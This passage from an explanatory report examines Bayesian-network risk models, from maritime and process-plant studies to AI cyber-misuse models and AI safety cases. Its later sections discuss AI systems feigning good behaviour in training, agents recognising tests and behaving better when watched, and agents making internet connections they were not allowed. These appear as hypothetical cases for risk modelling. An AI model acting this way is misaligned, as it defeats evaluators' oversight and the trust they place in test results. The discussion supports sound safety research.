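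Norway, Sweden, Denmark and Britain then shared the cost of a second study on whether ECDIS was also worthwhile on other ships. *Formal Safety Assessment of Electronic Chart Display and Information System (ECDIS)* (Fjæreide, Mikkelsen and colleagues, 2005) adapted the passenger-ship network to tankers and bulk carriers. The network supplied the causation probability, and a spreadsheet estimated how often ships on each route would be on a dangerous course.

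The team ran the network with and without ECDIS. A ship already on a dangerous course was about 36 per cent less likely to run aground with ECDIS, because officers had more time to navigate, a clearer view of the waterway and more efficient chart updates. Equipment and training would cost $75,000 per ship. The benefits in the table are avoided accident costs. The recorded rates are worldwide averages for each ship type.

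| Ship and route | Modelled groundings per ship-year | Recorded groundings per ship-year | Benefit per ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large oil tanker, Kuwait to Marseille | 0.070 | 0.0064 | $396,000 |
| Small product tanker, Mongstad to Stockholm | 0.12 | 0.0064 | $175,000 |
| Bulk carrier, Newcastle (Australia) to Tokyo | 0.032 | 0.016 | $295,000 |

Few people die when cargo ships run aground, so ECDIS would have cost between $15 million and $24 million per life saved if its other benefits were ignored. But it more than paid for itself by preventing damage and oil spills. Fjæreide and colleagues concluded that it was cost-effective for all types of ship in international trade, except smaller vessels, for which they could not set a clear size limit.

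That conclusion depends heavily on the modelled grounding rates, which are 11 and 19 times the recorded averages for the two tankers. The team attributed the difference to unreported minor groundings and the routes chosen. Scaled down to the recorded rates, the benefits would be about $36,000 for the large tanker and $9,000 for the small one, well below the cost. For the bulk carrier they would be about $148,000, still above the cost. These scaled figures understate the benefits, because unreported groundings are mostly cheap and the Norwegian coast is more dangerous than average waters. Still, the case for ECDIS on tankers depends on grounding rates that the accident records did not confirm.

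In 2009, IMO amended SOLAS, its main safety convention, to require ECDIS on most large ships in international trade. The requirement took effect in stages between 2012 and 2018. The network was therefore part of the evidence available before IMO adopted a worldwide rule, though a more conventional model with the same inputs could have supported the same decision.

The 36 per cent reduction also assumed that crews were trained to use the equipment and that electronic charts covered the whole route. DMAIB, Denmark's maritime accident investigation board, later studied ECDIS in use and found that some companies prescribed the settings, presumably because the system was complex and users lacked knowledge of it. The real reduction may therefore have been smaller.

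### One line of multiplication

Many process plants use layer of protection analysis (LOPA), which is much simpler than a full QRA. The analyst takes one accident scenario and multiplies the frequency of its initiating event by the PFDs of the barriers against it:

accident frequency = initiating frequency × PFD1 × PFD2 × ...

In effect, this calculates one branch of an event tree. The analyst then compares the result with the company's limit for that kind of accident.

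Suppose a pressure controller fails once in ten years, an operator fails to respond correctly to the alarm with probability 0.1, and an automatic shutdown fails on demand with probability 0.01. The vessel then bursts with a frequency of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 a year. If the company's limit is also 0.0001 a year, the plant needs no further barrier.

The multiplication is valid only if the barriers are independent of one another and of the initiating event. If the alarm and the controller use the same pressure transmitter, a strict analyst gives the alarm no credit. The frequency is then 0.001 a year, ten times the limit, and the plant needs another barrier with a PFD of 0.1 or less.

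A BN can give the alarm partial credit. If the transmitter causes 30 per cent of controller failures, the alarm fails with probability 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37, and the accident frequency is 0.00037 a year. This estimate is more accurate than either LOPA result, but it exceeds the limit, so the plant still needs the extra barrier. The BN would lead to a different decision from the strict analysis only if the limit lay between 0.00037 and 0.001.

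In *Bayesian networks make LOPA more effective, QRA more transparent and flexible*, Pasman and Rogers (2013) considered QRA ideal in principle, but wrote that companies treat it as a last resort because it takes so much effort, money and time. A BN could make LOPA more accurate without the expense of a full QRA, but each added dependence needs a probability, and LOPA is attractive largely because it needs so few probabilities.

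### What do the standards ask for?

IEC 61511 is the international standard for safety instrumented systems in process plants. It requires the analyst to identify hazards, decide how much each automatic safety function must reduce the risk, and check that the function does so. The analyst must also consider whether barriers could fail together. The standard does not prescribe a method, and its guidance describes LOPA among other options.

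NORSOK Z-013, the Norwegian offshore standard for risk and emergency preparedness assessment, requires the analyst to identify hazards, analyse their causes and consequences, and describe the resulting risk and its uncertainty. Næss and Hanea cite it as requiring a formal QRA.

Neither standard requires a BN. British law requires plant operators to show that risk is as low as reasonably practicable, which Ahmed says calls for accurate and robust risk assessments, but it does not require a BN either. Compliance therefore gives a company little reason to replace trees that already satisfy the regulator.

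### Why have companies not switched?

The most direct evidence comes from Næss and Hanea's small 2013 survey at DNV. They identified about 20 employees who had encountered BNs in their work, and 12 of them answered a questionnaire or met the project team. Four people, three of them team members, then discussed the results at a workshop. The survey did not include clients or a sample of analysts who had never used a BN.

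The survey's best-supported explanation is unfamiliarity with BNs, because this led one DNV unit to return to traditional methods after using influence diagrams to analyse project risk from about 1995 to 2005. The unit's analysts and customers did not know BNs well, which could make customers reluctant to accept the models. The survey also found that very few DNV employees had training in BNs and that those who did had little formal contact with one another.

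Existing models are another obstacle. DNV could produce a new QRA fairly quickly by reusing parts of old ones, while switching to BNs would partly mean starting again. Software can convert an old tree automatically, so the main work would be adding new variables, checking the results and training staff. Sharing models could reduce this work. IACS proposed in February 2026 that IMO keep all FSA studies in one place, partly so that analysts could reuse risk models that IMO's experts had already reviewed.

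DNV staff also thought that clients who wanted a QRA only for compliance would not pay for a more detailed one, and that some preferred a single figure to compare with a limit. This is plausible, given what the standards require, but it is a supplier's opinion of its customers. Interviews with operators and regulators would provide better evidence.

The price of software is a weaker explanation. Pasman and Rogers complain about the price of QRA software in general. In 2013 the BN program GeNIe was free, and the Elf model ran in less than a second on an ordinary laptop. However, DNV had not recommended a BN program to its staff, and a risk noted in the survey was that people might see BNs as competitors to the company's own software.

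Zhang considers poor data and dependence on experts the main difficulties in shipping. This is a researcher's judgement, but the DNV survey similarly found that large networks could take enormous effort to quantify. Converting a tree directly into a BN avoids this work, but gives a company little more than easier diagnosis.

Weak validation of BNs cannot by itself explain why companies prefer trees, because the evidence that trees predict accidents is also weak. When neither method is well validated, a manager has good reason to keep the one that staff and regulators already understand. Næss and Hanea do not list weak validation among the main obstacles to using BNs, but they say DNV had no clear idea where BNs would give enough commercial advantage over a traditional QRA.

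Many decisions may also not need a BN. Pasman and Rogers argue in *Can we verify and intrinsically validate risk assessment results?* that a partly quantitative method is enough for many cases, while complex ones need a fully quantitative analysis. This is two specialists' opinion, but the LOPA example shows how a rough calculation and a detailed one can lead to the same choice. Bow-ties are also easier to explain to a crew. According to the DNV survey, redrawing a bow-tie as a BN can hide the direct path from a threat to its consequences, because shared causes add arrows across the diagram.

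Næss and Hanea suggested that DNV could test whether the extra work is worthwhile by inviting clients whose QRAs it had already completed to take part, rebuilding some of those QRAs as BNs and comparing the two versions. If the project also recorded the hours spent and any decisions that changed, a client could judge what a BN would add and how much work it would take.

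## What does this record suggest for risk models of frontier AI?

Companies that develop frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, face the same problem as offshore and process engineers, because the worst accidents are too rare for their risk to be estimated by counting them. Most of these companies rely on capability thresholds, adding safeguards if a system can perform a certain dangerous task in tests. These tests don't estimate how much harm is likely or how far the safeguards reduce it. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to model risk with "state of the art" methods. The code does not define these methods, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a report that draws on a workshop with 22 experts. Some researchers have proposed using BNs to model these risks.

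### Nine models of AI-assisted cyber attacks

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, describe nine models built by the research organisation SaferAI and its partners. Each covers one type of cyber attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states, and multiplies four factors:

expected loss per year = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × P(an attempt succeeds) × loss per successful attack

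The team estimated these factors first for attackers without useful AI, then for attackers with unrestricted access to AI systems of increasing ability. The difference is called "uplift". The models leave out developers' safeguards against misuse and any new defences companies might adopt in response.

The team estimated each attack's probability of success by dividing it into steps taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of 14 attacker tactics such as gaining access to a network and moving through it. Every step has to succeed for the attack to succeed, so the model resembles one branch of an event tree in which the attacker must get past each barrier. The team decided against detailed attack trees because networks differ so much between companies and experts would have had to supply too many numbers.

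The root nodes of the Bayesian network are an AI system's scores on two benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software vulnerabilities. Each score is recorded as the hardest task the system can complete, and the other factors in the network depend on these scores. There are no data on how a benchmark score changes the number of ransomware gangs, so this link is based on judgement.

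Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts invited supplied the judgements for one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small company. A full set was 50 estimates per expert, one for each of ten factors at five levels of AI ability, and each estimate came with a range and reasons. The experts went through two rounds of the IDEA protocol. For the other eight scenarios, the team asked a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to simulate five specialists with different backgrounds, and one human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

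With the best AI systems of October 2025, the estimated loss was above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. With systems able to complete all the benchmark tasks, the estimates were higher still. None of the four factors was the main cause of the increase in every scenario.

In the other two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies, better AI appeared to lower the risk. The simulated experts argued that current AI tools could mislead skilled attackers, but part of the fall came from how they expressed uncertainty. For quantities such as losses, the team calculated the mean from the lowest value a, the most likely value m and the highest value b:

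mean = (a + 4m + b) / 6

Suppose the most likely loss is $2 million and the range is $1 million to $30 million. The mean is then $6.5 million. If a simulated expert keeps the most likely loss but lowers the top of the range to $4 million, the mean falls to $2.2 million. The simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, so the apparent benefit to defenders is weak evidence about real attacks.

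In the small-company scenario, the probabilities given by human and simulated experts differed by 6 per cent on average and never by more than 15 per cent. But for quantities such as the number of attackers, the simulated experts' estimates were up to 70 per cent lower. Because these differences multiply, the two groups' estimates of the increase in total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

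The workshop participants also worried that simulated experts come from the same kind of AI system whose risk they are estimating. Any blind spot in the system could also affect the estimate of its danger. Close agreement with human experts would not show that the simulated estimates are accurate, because nobody has checked the human estimates against outcomes either.

The benchmark scores are also out of date. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, tested in February 2025, solved about 20 per cent of the Cybench tasks. The team's "state of the art" setting used Claude Sonnet 4.5, which solved 55 per cent later that year, and developers have released stronger systems since. An analyst can enter newer scores, but once a system solves every task, the root node is in its highest state and the network cannot represent further improvement.

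### Does the network represent shared causes?

The SaferAI models multiply the probabilities of the steps in an attack, and the experts estimate each probability assuming that the previous step succeeded. The calculation is sound if the experts take full account of what earlier successes imply, which is hard to do in one's head.

In an illustrative attack with three steps, half of all companies have weak defences and half have strong ones. Each step succeeds with probability 0.9 against a weak company and 0.1 against a strong one. The average for each step is 0.5, and multiplying three averages gives 0.125. The correct probability is

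0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.1³ = 0.365

An attacker who completes the first step has probably found a weak company, so the second step succeeds with probability 0.82 and the third with probability 0.89. An expert who instead gives each step's average success rate across companies will make the attack look a third as likely as it is. With a node for the company's defences, the network would calculate these probabilities for the expert and show which companies are most at risk.

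Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their network cannot calculate the probability of one step given success in another. It therefore lacks much of what made BNs useful for offshore leaks. It does handle one dependence well, the one among a single expert's estimates. Each simulated attack uses factors from only one expert, so a pessimist's high estimates stay together instead of being averaged away.

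AI abilities also tend to improve together. As the workshop report notes, a system that is good at writing malicious software is probably good at hiding it too. The benchmark nodes capture part of this link, but most current AI risk models assume independence. One reason is that the number of possible links grows quickly, from 10 pairs among five parameters to 45 among ten. The workshop report gives this as a reason to keep models small. Using a common parent also reduces the number of probabilities the analyst must specify. Ten two-state factors that all depend on one two-state cause need only 21, but the analyst has to assume that this cause accounts for all the links between them.

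### Ten safeguards with the same weakness

Developers increasingly rely on several safeguards at once, in the hope that one will work if another fails. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) shows how much this depends on whether the safeguards fail independently. If ten safeguards each fail with probability 0.1, and harm requires all of them to fail, the probability of harm is one in 10 billion if the failures are independent, but 0.1 if the safeguards always fail together.

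Real safeguards are likely to lie between these extremes. As an illustration, suppose that one condition, such as the system having learned to feign good behaviour, holds with probability 0.01. Each safeguard fails with probability 0.9 if the condition holds and about 0.092 if it does not, so its average failure probability is still 0.1.

| Safeguards | Probability that all fail |
|---|---|
| Ten, independent | 0.0000000001 |
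| Ten, with the shared condition | 0.0035 |
| Twenty, with the shared condition | 0.0012 |
| Nine with the shared condition, plus one unaffected by it that fails with probability 0.2 | 0.0008 |
| Ten that always fail together | 0.1 |

The shared condition accounts for only 9 per cent of each safeguard's failures, but it makes a joint failure about 35 million times as likely as it would be if the safeguards failed independently. Replacing one safeguard with a different kind that fails twice as often helps more than adding ten of the same kind. Dung and Mai therefore recommend giving priority to techniques that fail under different conditions, even if they fail more often.

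They compared seven techniques for training AI systems to behave safely against seven conditions in which the techniques might fail. Training on human feedback, training on feedback from another AI system, and using a weaker system to supervise a stronger one all fit easily into current practice, and they shared most of their weaknesses. All three could fail if a system learned early on to deceive its trainers, or if judging an answer was not much easier than producing it. Two other techniques complemented each other better. In one, AI systems debate in front of a human judge, and in the other, researchers identify and adjust a system's internal activity. But six of the seven could fail if a system behaved well in training and differently elsewhere, so even a varied set of techniques may have a common cause of failure.

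These are theoretical judgements, and Dung and Mai do not estimate how likely any of the conditions are. An inspector can check whether a technician miscalibrated two level sensors, but no equally reliable test shows whether an AI system is feigning good behaviour. An analyst who adds a node for this condition will have to guess its probability. The graph would still show which safeguards depend on the condition, and a developer could act on that information even if the probability is unreliable.

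Shared doubts have the opposite effect on a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. Suppose the argument needs ten claims to be true and each has a 99 per cent chance. If the claims are independent, confidence in the conclusion is about 90 per cent. If they are either all true or all false, it stays at 99 per cent. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) note in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that simple ways of combining such claims often assume independence without good reason. To tell whether that assumption overstates or understates the risk, an analyst needs to know whether the parts of an argument back one another up or are all necessary.

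### What can AI incidents reveal?

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from the University of California, Berkeley, describes two attacks that the AI company Anthropic reported in 2025. In the first, a criminal with limited technical skills used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organisations in a month. In the second, AI carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work in an espionage campaign by a state-sponsored group.

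These cases prove that such attacks are possible, but a success rate cannot be calculated from them because nobody knows how many similar attempts failed. Attackers rarely publicise failures, and companies often keep attacks quiet. According to the workshop report, databases of software vulnerabilities usually do not record whether AI played a part, and near misses are poorly documented. Researchers who study ship collisions have the same problem when their reports leave out safe voyages.

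Tests of AI systems can supply the missing count of uneventful cases. Suppose, for illustration, that evaluators give an AI agent 100 tasks that do not permit internet access, and it connects anyway in eight. With a prior of Beta(1, 1), which treats every rate as equally likely, the posterior is Beta(9, 93), with a mean of 9/102, or 0.088. There is a 95 per cent chance that the rate lies between about 0.04 and 0.15.

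That range covers only the uncertainty from having 100 runs. It applies only to the version of the agent that was tested, with the same tools, instructions and mix of tasks. If the evaluators ran ten tasks ten times each, all eight incidents might come from a single task. The rate would then be 80 per cent for that task and perhaps close to zero for the others, and the 8 per cent average would be a poor forecast for a customer whose work resembled any one of the ten.

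The agent may also recognise that it is being tested, a problem that workshop participants raised about benchmarks and similar evaluations. If it recognised half of the runs as tests and behaved well in all of those, the rate in the other half would be 8 in 50, or 16 per cent. The updating methods for plant equipment do not need this correction, because being tested does not make a pressure valve work better. An analyst could add a node for whether the agent recognises a test, but would need evidence about how often it does so.

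The 0.088 figure is also not the probability of an accident, because an unauthorised connection is only a precursor to one. Each of the eight incidents was also a demand on the system that monitors the agent, so together they are the best available evidence about that barrier. If monitoring caught seven of them, a developer would learn more from studying the one it missed than from another hundred uneventful runs.

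A useful incident record would give the exact version of the AI system, its tools and permissions, the active safeguards and how each one performed. It would also include the number of comparable runs without an incident and any sign that the system had detected it was being tested. For attacks by people, it would include failed attempts and what the AI contributed. It would also list later changes to the system.

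AI developers have one advantage over plant operators, which is that they can run many copies of the same system at once. A hundred offshore platforms would need centuries to provide enough experience of rare accidents. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that an incident occurs in fewer than one run in 100,000 takes about 300,000 runs without one, which may be feasible for short tasks. But the result would be weak evidence about unusual conditions the tests left out, and developers may replace the system soon afterwards.

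### Where the comparison with plants breaks down

A reliability engineer can look up how often each part of a shutdown system fails, but AI systems have few parts with known failure rates. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, explain that developers fit a system's internal workings to data instead of designing them piece by piece, and so have no complete plan of its logic. A BN can still describe what surrounds the system, such as its permissions, its users and the monitoring. To model the system itself, the analyst has only its observed behaviour and some early methods for examining its internal activity.

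Touzet and colleagues also found that five safety-critical fields, including nuclear power and aviation, combine probability estimates with fixed design requirements. They want AI governance to do the same, but they point out that firm guarantees are difficult because current systems are opaque. In the meantime, a developer can impose some limits from outside the system, such as denying it access to certain equipment, as a cautious ship designer would enforce minimum distances separately from the risk model. These limits can fail, so they need testing like any other barrier.

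A larger difference is that attackers look for the weakest barrier and change their plans when a company strengthens it. In another illustrative example, an attacker can break in by stealing a password, with a success probability of 0.30, or through a software flaw, with a probability of 0.25. Better login checks then cut the probability for password theft to 0.05. A model in which the attacker always tries to steal a password will show an 83 per cent reduction in risk, but a sensible attacker will switch to the software flaw, so the real reduction will be only 17 per cent.

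An analyst could include that choice and the defenders' response in the network. A dynamic BN could represent several rounds of attack and defence, but each round requires more probability estimates, and tactics may change before anyone has finished making them. The workshop report suggests frequent new versions of simpler models instead, though participants doubted that the field had enough resources to keep up.

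Some failure paths will be missing from any list. The SaferAI method compares attacks with and without AI, so it has trouble with an attack that nobody could carry out before, because the baseline is zero and multiplying it gives no useful estimate. A leak term could cover unlisted paths, as it does in a noisy-OR gate, but there are no incident data to estimate it from. Workshop participants warned that many current methods may therefore give only a lower bound on total risk. A lower bound can show that a danger deserves attention but not that a system is safe enough to release.

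### Should a probability decide whether to release a system?

The Berkeley team want to use BNs for this kind of decision. They criticise AI companies' thresholds for relying on undefined words such as "meaningful" and "significant", and for treating a system as safe until it crosses a fixed line. They propose dividing a threshold into measurable variables, including AI abilities, attackers' behaviour and defences. A BN would combine these into the probability that the system had crossed the threshold, and analysts would update that probability as new evidence arrived.

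They use phishing to illustrate the first stage, choosing variables such as the volume of attacks and the realism of the messages. Useful data already exist for some of these. In one experiment they cite, people clicked on 54 per cent of messages from a largely automated AI system, about the same as for messages by human experts and far above the 12 per cent for ordinary phishing. This result could inform a node for a message's success, but it does not show how many criminals will use such a system or how much they will steal.

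Jackson and colleagues support their proposal with examples from shipping and the chemical industry. They say BNs have worked well there despite scarce data, but the record is weaker than they claim. One of their examples is the Croatian grounding network, whose developers did not test it against later accidents. Another is the domino-effect network for petrol tanks, where published estimates for a key input differ more than 100,000-fold. These examples show that researchers can build a network without much data, but not that its probabilities are accurate enough to serve as a legal or commercial limit.

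The Berkeley team propose testing Bayesian networks of AI risk with the validity framework that marine researchers have used. One check is whether a network would have predicted the two attacks of 2025 from earlier data. This would be informative only if its builders had not already designed the network around those attacks.

There is still a good argument for putting numbers on AI risk. Murray, Barrett and colleagues compare a forecast that AI will increase losses tenfold with one that it will increase them "significantly". If losses then stay flat, the first forecast is wrong, but whoever made the second can defend it by redefining "significantly". Numbers also help experts see exactly where they disagree. Two specialists who both call a risk "high" may discover, once they give numbers, that one expects ten times as many attackers as the other. They can then look for evidence on the number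 of attackers.

The argument against these models is that a detailed calculation can make guesses look like measurements. Workshop participants doubted that the available data justified more complex models, and warned that small changes to poorly supported inputs could change the conclusion. Suppose a regulator limits expected annual losses to $1 billion. If human experts estimate the losses at $3 billion and simulated experts estimate them at $300 million, the choice of experts determines whether the company may release the system.

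These two positions concern different uses of the same number, so they conflict less than they seem to. A rough estimate that is wrong by a factor of ten can still show which input needs more research, but it is not good enough for deciding whether a system falls just below a limit. Ranking safeguards requires a level of accuracy somewhere between the two. The workshop report suggests that several models could rank the same safeguard as most helpful while producing different estimates of total risk, and that this shared result would be useful. It would be much less useful if the models relied on the same benchmarks and simulated experts, as several shipping networks relied on DNV's numbers.

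Researchers can improve on this by forecasting events that happen often enough to check. The SaferAI ransomware model, for example, includes estimates of the number of attackers, how often they try and how often they succeed. Its developers could publish a forecast for the coming year and compare it with what happens, although they would have to separate the effect of AI from other changes. The number of phishing attacks recorded by one industry group roughly quadrupled between 2020 and 2025, but the count alone does not show how much of the increase AI caused.

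Forecasts of test results would be easier to check than forecasts of catastrophes. Before testing a new system, a developer could state how often it expects the system to break a rule and how often it expects monitoring to catch the violation. An independent evaluator could then run the tests. Accurate forecasts would not prove that the risk model behind them was right about catastrophes, but repeated bad ones would be a reason to distrust it. Plant operators had little incentive to adopt BNs once regulators accepted simpler methods. AI regulators have yet to settle on a method, so they could require such forecasts before companies come to rely on untested risk models.
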